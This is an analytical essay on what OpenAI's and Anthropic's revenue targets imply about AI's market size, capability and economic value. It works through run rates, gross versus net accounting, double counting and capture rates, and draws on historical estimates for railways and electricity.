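# What AI Labs' Revenue Targets Imply About AI Capability and Economic Impact

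## The targets and how to read them as forecasts

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest companies whose main business is training general-purpose AI models and selling access to them. Both are frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable general models. A revenue target is the revenue a lab tells investors to expect in a stated future year. Both labs have targets of about $200 billion a year or more by 2028 to 2030. Customers would pay that much only if AI did a great deal of useful work for them, so a target is also a rough forecast of how much work AI will be doing by then, and of how capable and widespread it must have become.

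OpenAI created the commercial market for these models when it released ChatGPT in 2022. It is still private and plans to list its shares in 2027, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Because Anthropic is now public, anyone can check its past revenue against a filing with the US securities regulator, while most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's revenue comes from leaks.

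### The current targets

Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, Reuters, August 14, 2026) attributes the figure to two people familiar with the company's finances. Bankers were then working out a price for Anthropic's shares as a multiple of revenue forecast two years ahead, which is further than usual. $200 billion is a convenient round number for calculations.

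The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports that in November 2025 Anthropic expected revenue of about $4.7 billion in 2025, $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and at most $70 billion in 2028. By August 2026, the expectation for 2028 had risen to about 2.8 times that $70 billion. The real revision may be larger, because $70 billion was the top of the earlier range and Wang does not describe the newer figure as a best case.

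OpenAI's main target is for a later year, 2030. In February 2026 the company projected revenue of more than $280 billion for that year, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). In the November 2025 plans that The Decoder describes, the 2030 figure was $200 billion, and OpenAI needed at least $100 billion in 2028 to satisfy its investors. For the shorter term, OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualized revenue would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI expects a $70bn revenue run rate by year-end, Bloomberg reports* (Dina, 2026).

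| Lab | Date of report | Target for | Amount | Type of case | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | November 2025 | 2028 | At most $70 billion | Best case | The Decoder |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 2028 | $190–200 billion | Company projection, case not stated | Wang |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | 2028 | At least $100 billion | Minimum to meet investors' expectations | The Decoder |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | 2030 | $200 billion | Company projection, case not stated | The Decoder |
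| OpenAI | February 2026 | 2030 | Over $280 billion | Company projection, case not stated | Ghaffary |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | End of 2026 | $70 billion or more, annualized | Forecast given to investors | Dina |

Some of the larger numbers are analysts' forecasts rather than company targets. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expect Anthropic's revenue to reach about $685 billion in 2030, including $586 billion from business customers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic’s IPO, sees $685B in revenue*. Goldman was one of the banks selling the shares, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Its forecast does not contradict Anthropic's own, which Stanciuc describes as much lower, because the two are for different years. Growing from $200 billion in 2028 to $685 billion in 2030 would take growth of about 85% a year, which is fast but compatible with the company's projection.

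In June, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) worked backward from a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic to the revenue that would justify it. It estimated that the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. This range depends on the valuation and need not match what anyone at Anthropic expects. A lower valuation would require less revenue, and the research firm New Constructs, which Stanciuc also cites, valued the company at as little as $144 billion, less than the revenue Anthropic projects for 2028 alone.

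### Putting the figures on one basis

A reader comparing two revenue figures has to know whether each is a run rate or recognized revenue. A run rate is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a full year. Recognized revenue is what a company's accounts record for a period that has ended. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription income, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). For example, $4 billion of usage-based sales in 28 days and $1 billion of subscription income in a month would give a run rate of $64 billion.

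OpenAI's method is less clear. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes a similar mix of income from active subscriptions and a yearly projection of usage, but OpenAI declined to explain its calculation when Forlini asked.

When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is much higher than its recognized revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the whole year was about half that. (Stanciuc puts Goldman's $685 billion at nearly 150 times the year's sales, which implies sales of a little over $4.5 billion.) In 2026, Anthropic had a run rate of about $81 billion on October 31 and had recognized $33.2 billion in the nine months to September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic warns that the run rate is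 not a forecast and is based on internal data that no outsider has verified.

The annual targets in the table most naturally refer to calendar-year revenue. Under steady growth, this is close to the run rate in the middle of the year, so $200 billion in 2028 means a run rate of about $200 billion around July 2028. If revenue were doubling every year, the run rate would be near $140 billion in January and near $280 billion in December. A headline early in 2028 that Anthropic had reached a $200 billion run rate would therefore mean the company was ahead of its target, while the same headline in December would mean it had probably missed.

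Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud companies differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run marketplaces where their customers can buy AI models, and nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through them, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic counts these sales gross, meaning it books the full price the customer pays, which *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms from the prospectus. OpenAI counts them net, booking only the cut it receives from the cloud company. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that this difference inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

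The conversion is simple in form:

net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − share sold through clouds × cloud company's cut)

If half of Anthropic's sales in 2028 go through clouds and the clouds keep 20% (a guess for illustration), $200 billion gross is $180 billion net. With a 30% cut, it is $170 billion net. This difference is real but small next to the other uncertainties. Net revenue is the right measure of what a lab earns. To estimate how much customers are willing to pay for AI, it is better to use gross revenue, which means adjusting OpenAI's figures upward.

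Best cases should be compared with other best cases, and each forecast should be given with its date. OpenAI's $280 billion target dates from when its annualized revenue had only recently passed $20 billion. Reuters reported Anthropic's 2028 projection in August 2026, citing unnamed sources, and by then the company's run rate had reportedly reached about $65 billion. Comparing an old target from one lab with a new target from the other misrepresents their relative ambitions.

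### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

Press reports in autumn 2026 got OpenAI's run rate wrong by about $20 billion, and much of the error came from mixing different ways of counting revenue. Dina sets out the sequence. In August, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. That figure included payments OpenAI used to receive when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to cloud customers, although those payments had stopped around April. On September 29, Axios put the run rate at nearly $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that it had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September.

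News outlets differ on where the error came from. The Financial Times traced the $70 billion to OpenAI's investors, who had tried to produce a number directly comparable with Anthropic's. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an event, but a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

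The arithmetic at least fits The Information's version. Growth of 70% on the $40 billion reported in August gives $68 billion. At the same rate, a total of $50 billion would imply only about $29 billion in June. Applying the correct growth rate to the wrong base would give almost exactly the number Axios published.

The mistake changes the growth rate that the long-range target implies. To take in $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI would have to grow about 45% a year from a run rate of $70 billion in September 2026, but about 58% a year from $50 billion. One day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. That now looks doubtful. Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the run rate was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal expectations. It would have to rise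 by 40% in December to reach $70 billion.

### The growth record since 2023

The latest run rates are about $81 billion for Anthropic, at the end of October, and about $50 billion for OpenAI, at the end of November. You and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the two labs' combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. It roughly tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it grew at a pace that would have multiplied it by 7.5 over a full year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

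The August total was probably somewhat too high, because the $40 billion it includes for OpenAI contained the discontinued Microsoft revenue. Growth in 2026 was therefore probably somewhat less extreme than that total implies. The latest figures for the two labs add up to about $131 billion, more than four times the level at the start of the year, though this sum mixes gross with net accounting and October with November figures.

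Growth appears to have slowed since the spring, mostly at OpenAI. You and Bye note that the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn against taking such calculations literally. At Anthropic the evidence is mixed. Cape Fear Advisors describe the third quarter, with revenue of about $16.9 billion, as the first in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the previous quarter. But the run rate then rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is a 14% increase in one month, or nearly fivefold growth if it continued for a year.

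To meet its target, Anthropic has to grow from $81 billion in October 2026 to about $200 billion in the middle of 2028, which is about 72% a year, or 67% for the lower end of its range. OpenAI has to grow from $50 billion in November 2026 to $280 billion in the middle of 2030, or about 62% a year. Wang reports that Anthropic's run rate grew more than tenfold a year in each of the three years through early 2026, so its target already implies a drastic slowdown. A reader who finds $200 billion absurd is predicting an even sharper one, starting about now.

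Anthropic's last set of targets was also much too low. Its November 2025 plan had a best case of $15.2 billion in revenue for 2026, and the company recognized more than twice that in the first nine months. If fourth-quarter revenue equals the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about $50 billion, well above the plan's best case for 2027. This is some evidence that Anthropic's forecasts are not just sales talk, but it comes from one forecast in one exceptional year. OpenAI's shortfall in November shows that targets can also be too high.

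### From revenue to economic growth

To turn a revenue target into a forecast about AI, we have to estimate the value that buyers receive, then the amount of work AI does to provide it, the capability that work requires, and the effect on economic growth. Each step needs an assumption that the target does not supply. The forecast also assumes that the lab believes the targets it gives investors. A company raising money has reasons to set high targets, but Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, so it would lose a lot of money if its target proved too high.

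**From revenue to value.** Buyers normally pay less for a product than it is worth to them. The capture rate is the seller's revenue divided by the total economic value that its product creates, so that

value created = revenue ÷ capture rate

Revenue of $200 billion would mean $1 trillion of value if Anthropic captured 20% of the value, or $400 billion if it captured 50%. Dividing revenue by the share captured also assumes that customers know what they are getting. Some firms are still experimenting and may find that they have overpaid. Some of the spending may not reflect any value to society. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies.

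**From value to work.** Here two more quantities come in. The substitution share is the part of a lab's revenue that pays for work people would otherwise have been paid to do. A company that uses Claude to answer customers' emails in place of hired staff falls under it. A student who asks ChatGPT for help with homework mostly does not, and neither does an advertiser who buys space next to the answer. The relative price is what a buyer pays for AI to do a task, divided by what human labor would cost for the same task. Together they give

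human labor replaced, at its usual cost = revenue × substitution share ÷ relative price

With a substitution share of one half and a relative price of one quarter (again only for illustration), $200 billion of revenue would mean that AI replaces $400 billion of human labor. Dividing that by the wage bill, which is the total annual pay and benefits of workers in an economy, gives the share of labor that the target implies AI will do. The choice of economy matters a lot because Anthropic has customers in many countries, while the American wage bill covers only American workers.

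This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the substitution share and the relative price could each be half or double the values chosen, the highest answer is sixteen times the lowest. The assumptions also constrain one another. Where AI does a task exactly as well as the person it replaces, the value to the buyer is roughly the labor cost saved, so the relative price and the capture rate are nearly the same number. It is therefore inconsistent to assume both very cheap AI labor and a very high capture rate for the same work.

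**From work to capability.** This is probably the weakest link, because revenue can grow for two reasons. AI models can improve, so that customers pay for tasks the models could not do before. More firms and households can also start using existing models, which economists call diffusion. You and Bye argue that both have been key to revenue growth over the last four years, and that the balance between them matters for future growth because diffusion slows once most potential customers have adopted a technology.

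The history offers some evidence that capability plays a large role in revenue growth. OpenAI reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, when its main product was access to GPT-3, an early text model. ChatGPT and the stronger model GPT-4 raised that to an annualized $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suggest that something similar happened around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, crossed a threshold of usefulness. In this view, revenue follows a series of stacked S-shaped curves, each starting with a new capability and flattening as its market fills up. Nobody knows how many such thresholds remain.

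The same paper also gives the best reason for caution, a scenario in which AI improves briskly until August 2027, the two labs' combined revenue passes $300 billion a year, and all progress then stops. Even then, the paper predicts, diffusion alone would eventually make AI a trillion-dollar industry. So a revenue target does not imply a specific level of capability. Moderately better AI in nearly every office could produce the same $200 billion as far better AI in a few industries, so a reader has to decide which tasks the money is likely to pay for before saying what AI must be able to do.

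**From work to growth.** AI adds to growth when it does work for less than people would, or does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Revenue does not measure this gain. If a firm pays a lab $1 million for AI and cuts $1 million from its payroll, it produces the same output at the same cost. Economists usually measure technology's effect on growth by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. To estimate AI's effect on TFP from the work it does, one must assume how much cheaper or better that work becomes. To estimate the effect on total output, one must also assume that people whose tasks AI takes over find other productive work. The gains can also come well after the revenue, because firms often spend money on a new technology long before they have reorganized to benefit from it.

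Forecasts about AI often use two other terms, which belong to different steps of this chain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to a level of capability at which AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive are comparable only if they use the same one. Transformative AI is defined by its effect, which is to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Either could in principle come first. AGI might spread too slowly to transform the economy right away, and AI that fell short of people in many respects might still transform it if it were cheap and widely used.

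The second idea becomes relevant within a few years if the recent trend continues. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate that it would "very naively" equal the present world economy in about six years. They conclude that within those six years either growth will slow or AI will dramatically reshape the economy, and they don't offer the extrapolation itself as a reasonable forecast. Anthropic's target implies slower growth, with revenue multiplying by about 1.7 each year, but from a base so large that the work behind the revenue could still amount to a noticeable part of what people are now paid to do.

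## Adding up the labs' targets to find the total market they imply

Anthropic and OpenAI sell to many of the same customers, so even if each target looks plausible alone, the two together might not be. Their sum also gives a rough forecast of what the world will spend on AI. Calculating it involves using the same year and the same method of counting sales for both labs, counting money only once when more than one company reports it as revenue, and then allowing for other AI sellers.

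### OpenAI's revenue in 2028

Anthropic's target is for 2028, but the latest figures for OpenAI are for 2027 and 2030. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times the $35 billion it expects for 2026, according to reports by The Information and the Financial Times cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). In a July 2026 presentation obtained by the Financial Times, the company projects $350 billion for 2030, up from the $280 billion it projected in February. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) summarizes the presentation's numbers.

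The simplest way to fill in 2028 is to assume the same percentage growth every year from 2027 to 2030:

2028 revenue = $105 billion × (350 ÷ 105)^(1/3) ≈ $157 billion

This is growth of about 49% a year. The July presentation also forecast total revenue of about $840 billion for 2026 to 2030, which provides a check. Subtracting $36 billion for 2026 (the July figure), $105 billion for 2027 and $350 billion for 2030 leaves $349 billion for 2028 and 2029 together. Steady growth from $105 billion would give $391 billion for those two years, so the $157 billion estimate for 2028 is probably a little high. OpenAI may also have raised its 2027 forecast after July. Revenue of $90 billion in 2027, growing 57% a year after that, would bring the five-year total to almost exactly $840 billion and put 2028 at about $142 billion.

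Either number is far above the $86 billion that OpenAI projected for 2028 in early 2025, according to figures from The Information that The Decoder reproduces. But the new path already looks difficult in its first year. To take in $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would need a run rate about that high by mid-year, roughly double the $50 billion of late November. If it took in $75 billion instead and then grew 49%, its 2028 revenue would be only $112 billion. The interpolation's 2030 endpoint is even less reliable, and Peers asks in *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses* how anyone can take revenue forecasts that far out seriously.

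Adding Anthropic's $200 billion to $142–157 billion gives a combined target of roughly $350 billion for 2028.

### Counting each dollar once

Converting OpenAI's net figure to Anthropic's gross basis probably raises it only slightly. An earlier OpenAI projection for 2030 had $40 billion of its $284 billion in revenue coming from its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The $40 billion includes sales through Microsoft's cloud. (This breakdown comes from Aigazine, a minor site relaying The Information.) If the API brings in the same 14% of revenue in 2028, and half of that comes through cloud providers that keep 20% of what customers pay, customers would pay about $3 billion more than OpenAI records as revenue. If the providers kept 50%, the difference would be $11 billion, which is still less than the uncertainty in the interpolation.

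Adding up the revenues of companies that sell to one another causes a much larger error. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that runs on the labs' models. When a customer pays Cursor $100, about $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI, and about $30 of that goes on to a cloud company for computing. The three companies' revenues add up to $190, but the customer spent only $100. The research group Exponential View built financial models of more than 1,000 firms to avoid this double counting.

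We can get the right total by counting only what the final customer pays, or by counting what each company keeps after paying the others, which is $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud company. The combined target of $350 billion already includes the $60 the lab receives in this example. To get total spending on AI, we add the $40 Cursor keeps but nothing for the cloud company, because the lab pays for computing out of its $60. We also don't need to add the cut that Amazon or Google takes for reselling Claude, because Anthropic's gross revenue already includes it.

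Mixing the two methods can overstate the market. Customers spent about $30 billion on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code and the like) in the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Application makers kept $2.5 billion of this, model developers kept $5 billion, and $22.5 billion went to data center operators. Model developers therefore kept about 17% of the spending. Dividing $350 billion by 17% would give a market of more than $2 trillion, which is much too high because the $350 billion is what the labs take in before they pay for computing.

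### From two labs to the whole market

Ideally, we would now add the AI revenue of Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. The smaller companies would not change the total much. You and Bye note that every other company devoted to developing models, including the Chinese labs, France's Mistral, and xAI before SpaceX acquired it, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. If five of them had reached $1 billion by mid-2026 and then tripled their revenue every year, they would add $45 billion in 2028.

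Google and Meta are harder. They use AI throughout search, advertising and other products that already made money, so an estimate of their AI revenue depends mostly on how one divides up those businesses. It is easier to start from the two labs' share of the market:

total market = the two labs' revenue ÷ their share of what customers pay

Exponential View put the whole generative AI market at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, with duplicates removed. The $105 billion that You and Bye give for OpenAI and Anthropic in August is 60% of that. The true share was probably lower, because the market was approaching $200 billion by August and the $105 billion included payments from Microsoft that OpenAI no longer received. With OpenAI at about $30 billion and Anthropic at $65 billion, the share would be close to half.

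| Assumed share of the two labs in 2028 | Implied total market | Multiple of the mid-2026 market | Share of a $120 trillion world economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $438 billion | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| 60% | $583 billion | 3.3 | 0.5% |
| 50% | $700 billion | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 40% | $875 billion | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 30% | $1,167 billion | 6.7 | 1.0% |

These totals are illustrative and depend most on the labs' assumed share of the market. If that share is 60%, the labs' targets imply a market of about $580 billion. A lower share makes the targets harder to meet, because the labs would need a bigger market to reach the same revenue.

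The labs' share could fall. The Business Engineer reports that the combined share of tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models on OpenRouter fell from 72% to 33% in a year, as users moved to DeepSeek, MiniMax and other Chinese developers. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, and tokens are the small units of text that models process. The drop is weak evidence about the labs' current share of revenue, because Chinese models are cheap and OpenRouter attracts customers who are unusually willing to switch. But it does show that some buyers will leave when they can easily compare prices.

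### Comparing the total with existing spending

A market of $580 billion in 2028 would be 3.3 times Exponential View's $175 billion, which means growth of about 83% a year for two years. That is slower than the recent growth in the revenue that application makers and model developers keep, which has been nearly tripling every year. The $175 billion is a run rate. Starting instead from Exponential View's total for the preceding twelve months, $110 billion, would exaggerate the growth the targets require.

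Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* shows that other estimates of "the AI market" range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion for 2025 alone. The low figure, from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, covers American companies' spending on generative AI. The market researcher IDC counted $307 billion for what it calls AI solutions. The high figure is a forecast by Gartner, another market researcher, of all AI spending worldwide. Dubach considers each correct within its own scope. The implied market for 2028 is sixteen times the low figure and about 40% of the high one, so choosing the wrong estimate can greatly change the conclusion. Exponential View's estimate is the best match for the labs' targets because it also measures what customers pay for generative AI.

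The world spends well over $1 trillion a year on software, more than that on IT services, and a little over $1 trillion on advertising. Cloud services bring in somewhat less than $1 trillion, part of which is also software spending. The $580 billion total would therefore equal a third to a half of current software spending. Companies will probably move some money from ordinary software to AI, but they seem unlikely to move that much by 2028. Most of the total would have to come from growth in technology budgets, from advertising, or from money that now pays for labor.

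The Business Engineer puts the American IT sector at 9.4% of US GDP, and generative AI revenue in mid-2026 at the equivalent of 0.42%. If that revenue grew 3.3-fold, it would equal about 1.4% of today's US GDP. That would be only 15% of the size of the IT sector, but very large for an industry that hardly existed in 2022.

The total looks small next to what the industry is spending on data centers. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several independent estimates and finds that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year of additional AI revenue by 2030 to justify their investments. Starting from $580 billion in 2028, the market would have to slightly more than double two years in a row to reach even the lower figure. The comparison is loose, because the paper puts the requirement at five to six times current revenue, which implies a much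 broader definition of AI revenue than Exponential View's. The paper also argues that AI is a bubble. Still, both labs could plausibly hit their 2028 targets while the companies that built the data centers earn a poor return.

### Whether both labs can hit their targets

If AI spending had stayed at $175 billion a year, the two plans would be impossible, since Anthropic's target alone is larger than that. How much business the labs would have to take from others depends on how fast the market grows:

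share the two labs need = $350 billion ÷ total market in 2028

If the market grew 50% a year from mid-2026, it would reach about $394 billion, and the two labs would need 89% of it. Everyone else's revenue would have to fall from about $70 billion to $44 billion. If the market grew 83% a year, the labs could meet their targets with the same 60% share, and everyone else's revenue would more than triple. If it tripled every year, it would reach almost $1.6 trillion, and the labs would need 22% of it. The market has to grow about 55% a year for both labs to meet their targets without other sellers' combined revenue falling. If growth is slower, the labs can meet them only by taking revenue from competitors, and it becomes more likely that at least one lab misses.

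Growth well above 55% is possible partly because customers are starting to use AI in ways that consume many more tokens. According to The Business Engineer, a coding conversation of several turns uses about 3,400 tokens, while a task that a coding agent carries out by itself uses about 4.2 million. Lower prices also seem to increase total spending. A 10% price cut has led customers to use 12% to 18% more tokens, which raises spending by 1% to 6%. It is unclear whether this will continue at much larger volumes.

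In the third quarter of 2026, both labs' revenue grew about 50% on the previous quarter, to nearly $17 billion at Anthropic and about $10 billion at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Since then, OpenAI's run rate has been roughly flat, while Anthropic's rose by $10 billion in October. This is consistent with Anthropic beginning to win customers from OpenAI, though two months of run rates are weak evidence.

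The plans also overlap less than the totals suggest. In OpenAI's earlier projection of $284 billion for 2030, $150 billion came from consumers, through subscriptions and advertising, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI told investors to expect $25 billion of advertising revenue in 2028 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2028 figure would be about 2% of what the world now spends on advertising. OpenAI would compete for much of that money with Google and Meta, and for hardly any of it with Anthropic.

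OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly for business customers, and OpenAI has already cut its prices sharply to win them from Anthropic. Goldman's forecast for Anthropic has 86% of 2030 revenue coming from businesses, and OpenAI's projection has 42%, counting the API. Applying these shares to the 2028 targets gives a rough estimate of $170 billion in business revenue for Anthropic and $65 billion for OpenAI, or $235 billion together. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, 3.2 times as much as in 2024. Spending would have to grow about 85% a year for three years to reach $235 billion. That probably overstates the growth needed worldwide, because Menlo's figure covers only the United States. But the $37 billion also includes spending on other sellers, which expect to grow too.

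## Estimating how much of a technology's value its sellers collect

The value implied by Anthropic's $200 billion target depends heavily on the capture rate. With R for revenue, V for the value created and c for the capture rate,

V = R ÷ c

V is the most customers would pay rather than go without the product, so it includes the price they pay. Economists call the rest of V consumer surplus, even when the customer is a company. A firm that pays $30 a month for a subscription but would pay up to $100 gets $70 of surplus, and c is 30%.

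| Capture rate | Value implied by $200 billion of revenue | Share of a $120 trillion world economy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $400 billion | 0.3% |
| 30% | $667 billion | 0.6% |
| 20% | $1 trillion | 0.8% |
| 10% | $2 trillion | 1.7% |
| 5% | $4 trillion | 3.3% |
| 2% | $10 trillion | 8.3% |

Moving from the top of the table to the bottom multiplies the answer by 25, while switching Anthropic from gross to net accounting changes its revenue by perhaps 10% to 15%. The choice of c therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and every later estimate that starts from value depends on it. Nobody can observe V directly, so the evidence on c comes from studies of older technologies and from surveys of people who use AI.

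### Why Nordhaus's 2.2% does not apply to revenue

The best-known figure comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who estimated in a 2004 working paper that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation (reported in Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!*, 2004). His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) extended the work to major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains.

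Nordhaus estimated Schumpeterian profits, the profits a firm earns from innovating beyond a normal return on its capital, for American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001. He did this with equations he derived linking these profits to productivity growth. His 2.2% combines two numbers. Innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain from an innovation, and that share then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up, while society keeps benefiting. The estimate is an average over every kind of innovation, including small improvements that no one could patent, so it is weak evidence about an industry with two dominant sellers. Nordhaus also inferred the profits from aggregate statistics instead of observing them at particular firms.

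The 2.2% figure covers only innovators' extra profits, but people often treat it as revenue. Cafe Hayek did so when it concluded that society pays $2.20 for every $100 of welfare it gets from innovation. Society also pays the innovators' costs, which are usually much larger than their extra profits.

Suppose a company sells $100 of software that costs it $90 to provide, including a normal return for investors. Its extra profit is $10. If that is 2.2% of the net gain to society, as Nordhaus's ratio implies, the net gain is about $455. Customers receive $445 of that gain after paying $100, so the software is worth $545 to them, and the capture rate (revenue divided by value) is 18%. If the costs were $98, the same 2.2% would imply a value of only $189 and a capture rate of 53%. Dividing Anthropic's $200 billion by 2.2% gives $9.1 trillion, which would be right only if the company had no costs.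 The ratio can't be applied to OpenAI, which is losing money.

### Railways

A better approach is to compare what sellers of an earlier technology took in with what the technology was worth. Economic historians have studied railways most closely. Robert Fogel pioneered this work in the 1960s, defining the social saving of American railroads as the extra cost of shipping the same goods between the same places without them. He found that the saving on freight was at most 4.7% of American output in 1890, and concluded that railroads had not been indispensable to growth. *Social savings* (Leunig 2010) reviews the method and the arguments about it.

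To get a capture rate we also need the railroads' receipts. Fishlow (1966), in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910*, gives traffic and average rates for 1890. Railroads carried 80 billion ton-miles of freight at 0.92 cents each, which comes to $736 million, and 12.1 billion passenger-miles at 2.20 cents, or $266 million. American GDP was about $12 billion, judging by a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute that equates 25% of it with about $3 billion. Fogel's 4.7% is then about $564 million. Without railroads, shippers would have had to pay their actual freight bills plus this saving, so

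c = 736 ÷ (736 + 564) ≈ 57%

This is far above 2.2%, mainly because Fogel assumed that most long-distance freight would have gone by canal, which was already fairly cheap. He also surveyed routes for 37 more canals that he thought would have been worth building. He calculated that if horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have exceeded a third of national income, which would put the capture rate for freight at no more than about 16%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what customers would have used instead, even when the railroads and their receipts are the same. For AI, one lab's model may be worth little to a customer who could easily switch to a competitor's, while having AI at all may be worth much more when the alternative is hiring people.

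Fogel's estimate may be too low for other reasons. Albert Fishlow, who did comparable work at the same time, put the saving at about twice Fogel's figure, which would lower the capture rate for freight to 39%. The economic historian Paul David objected that cheap transport let other industries grow and cut their own costs. He suggested that the full benefits could be ten times the social saving, which would lower c to about 12%. Leunig accepts the principle but notes that David neither gave examples of such industries nor estimated the effect.

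*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) estimates a similar effect using county records from the Census of Manufactures. Many counties were producing too little because of high markups, scarce credit and other distortions, so when railroads gave their factories access to more customers, output rose by more than costs. The paper estimates that without railroads, and with the same population, American productivity would have been 5.5% lower in 1890. Adding 2.7% for higher transport costs brings the total loss to 8.2%. Total railroad receipts were about 8.3% of GDP, which gives a capture rate of about 50%.

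They also consider a case in which fewer immigrants come because the country is poorer. The productivity loss is then 27%, although much of it is output that those immigrants would have produced elsewhere. In this case, railroads earned society a 48% annual return on $8 billion of capital, or about $3.8 billion. The railroads captured only 7% of that return, or about $0.27 billion. This 7% is again a share of net gains. Adding the other $3.6 billion to the $1.0 billion that customers paid gives a total value of about $4.6 billion, so the railroads' capture rate on revenue was 22%, three times their profit-based rate that year.

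All these ratios except the last two leave out passengers, who also saved time. Leunig's *Time is Money* estimates that lower fares and faster journeys on British railways were worth about 14% of national income in 1912, mostly because of the time saved. Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) reports that British railway receipts averaged about 6% of GDP between 1870 and 1910. Those two figures imply a capture rate of 30%, before counting any savings on freight.

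Social savings can also greatly exaggerate value, because they assume people would have made every journey at the old price. When a price falls a lot, people start buying things they didn't think were worth the old price. Leunig works through an estimate for English and Welsh passengers in 1865, when rail travel cost at most an eighth as much as stagecoach travel. The social saving in that estimate is 4.5 times the true gain in consumer surplus.

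### Electricity, computers and the delay before the gains

For electricity and computers, historians mostly use growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth into the contributions of labor, different kinds of capital and total factor productivity (TFP). Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth from 1899 to 1929. These contributions accumulate, so a year's sales should be compared with the total so far, which by this estimate was about 15% of output in 1929.

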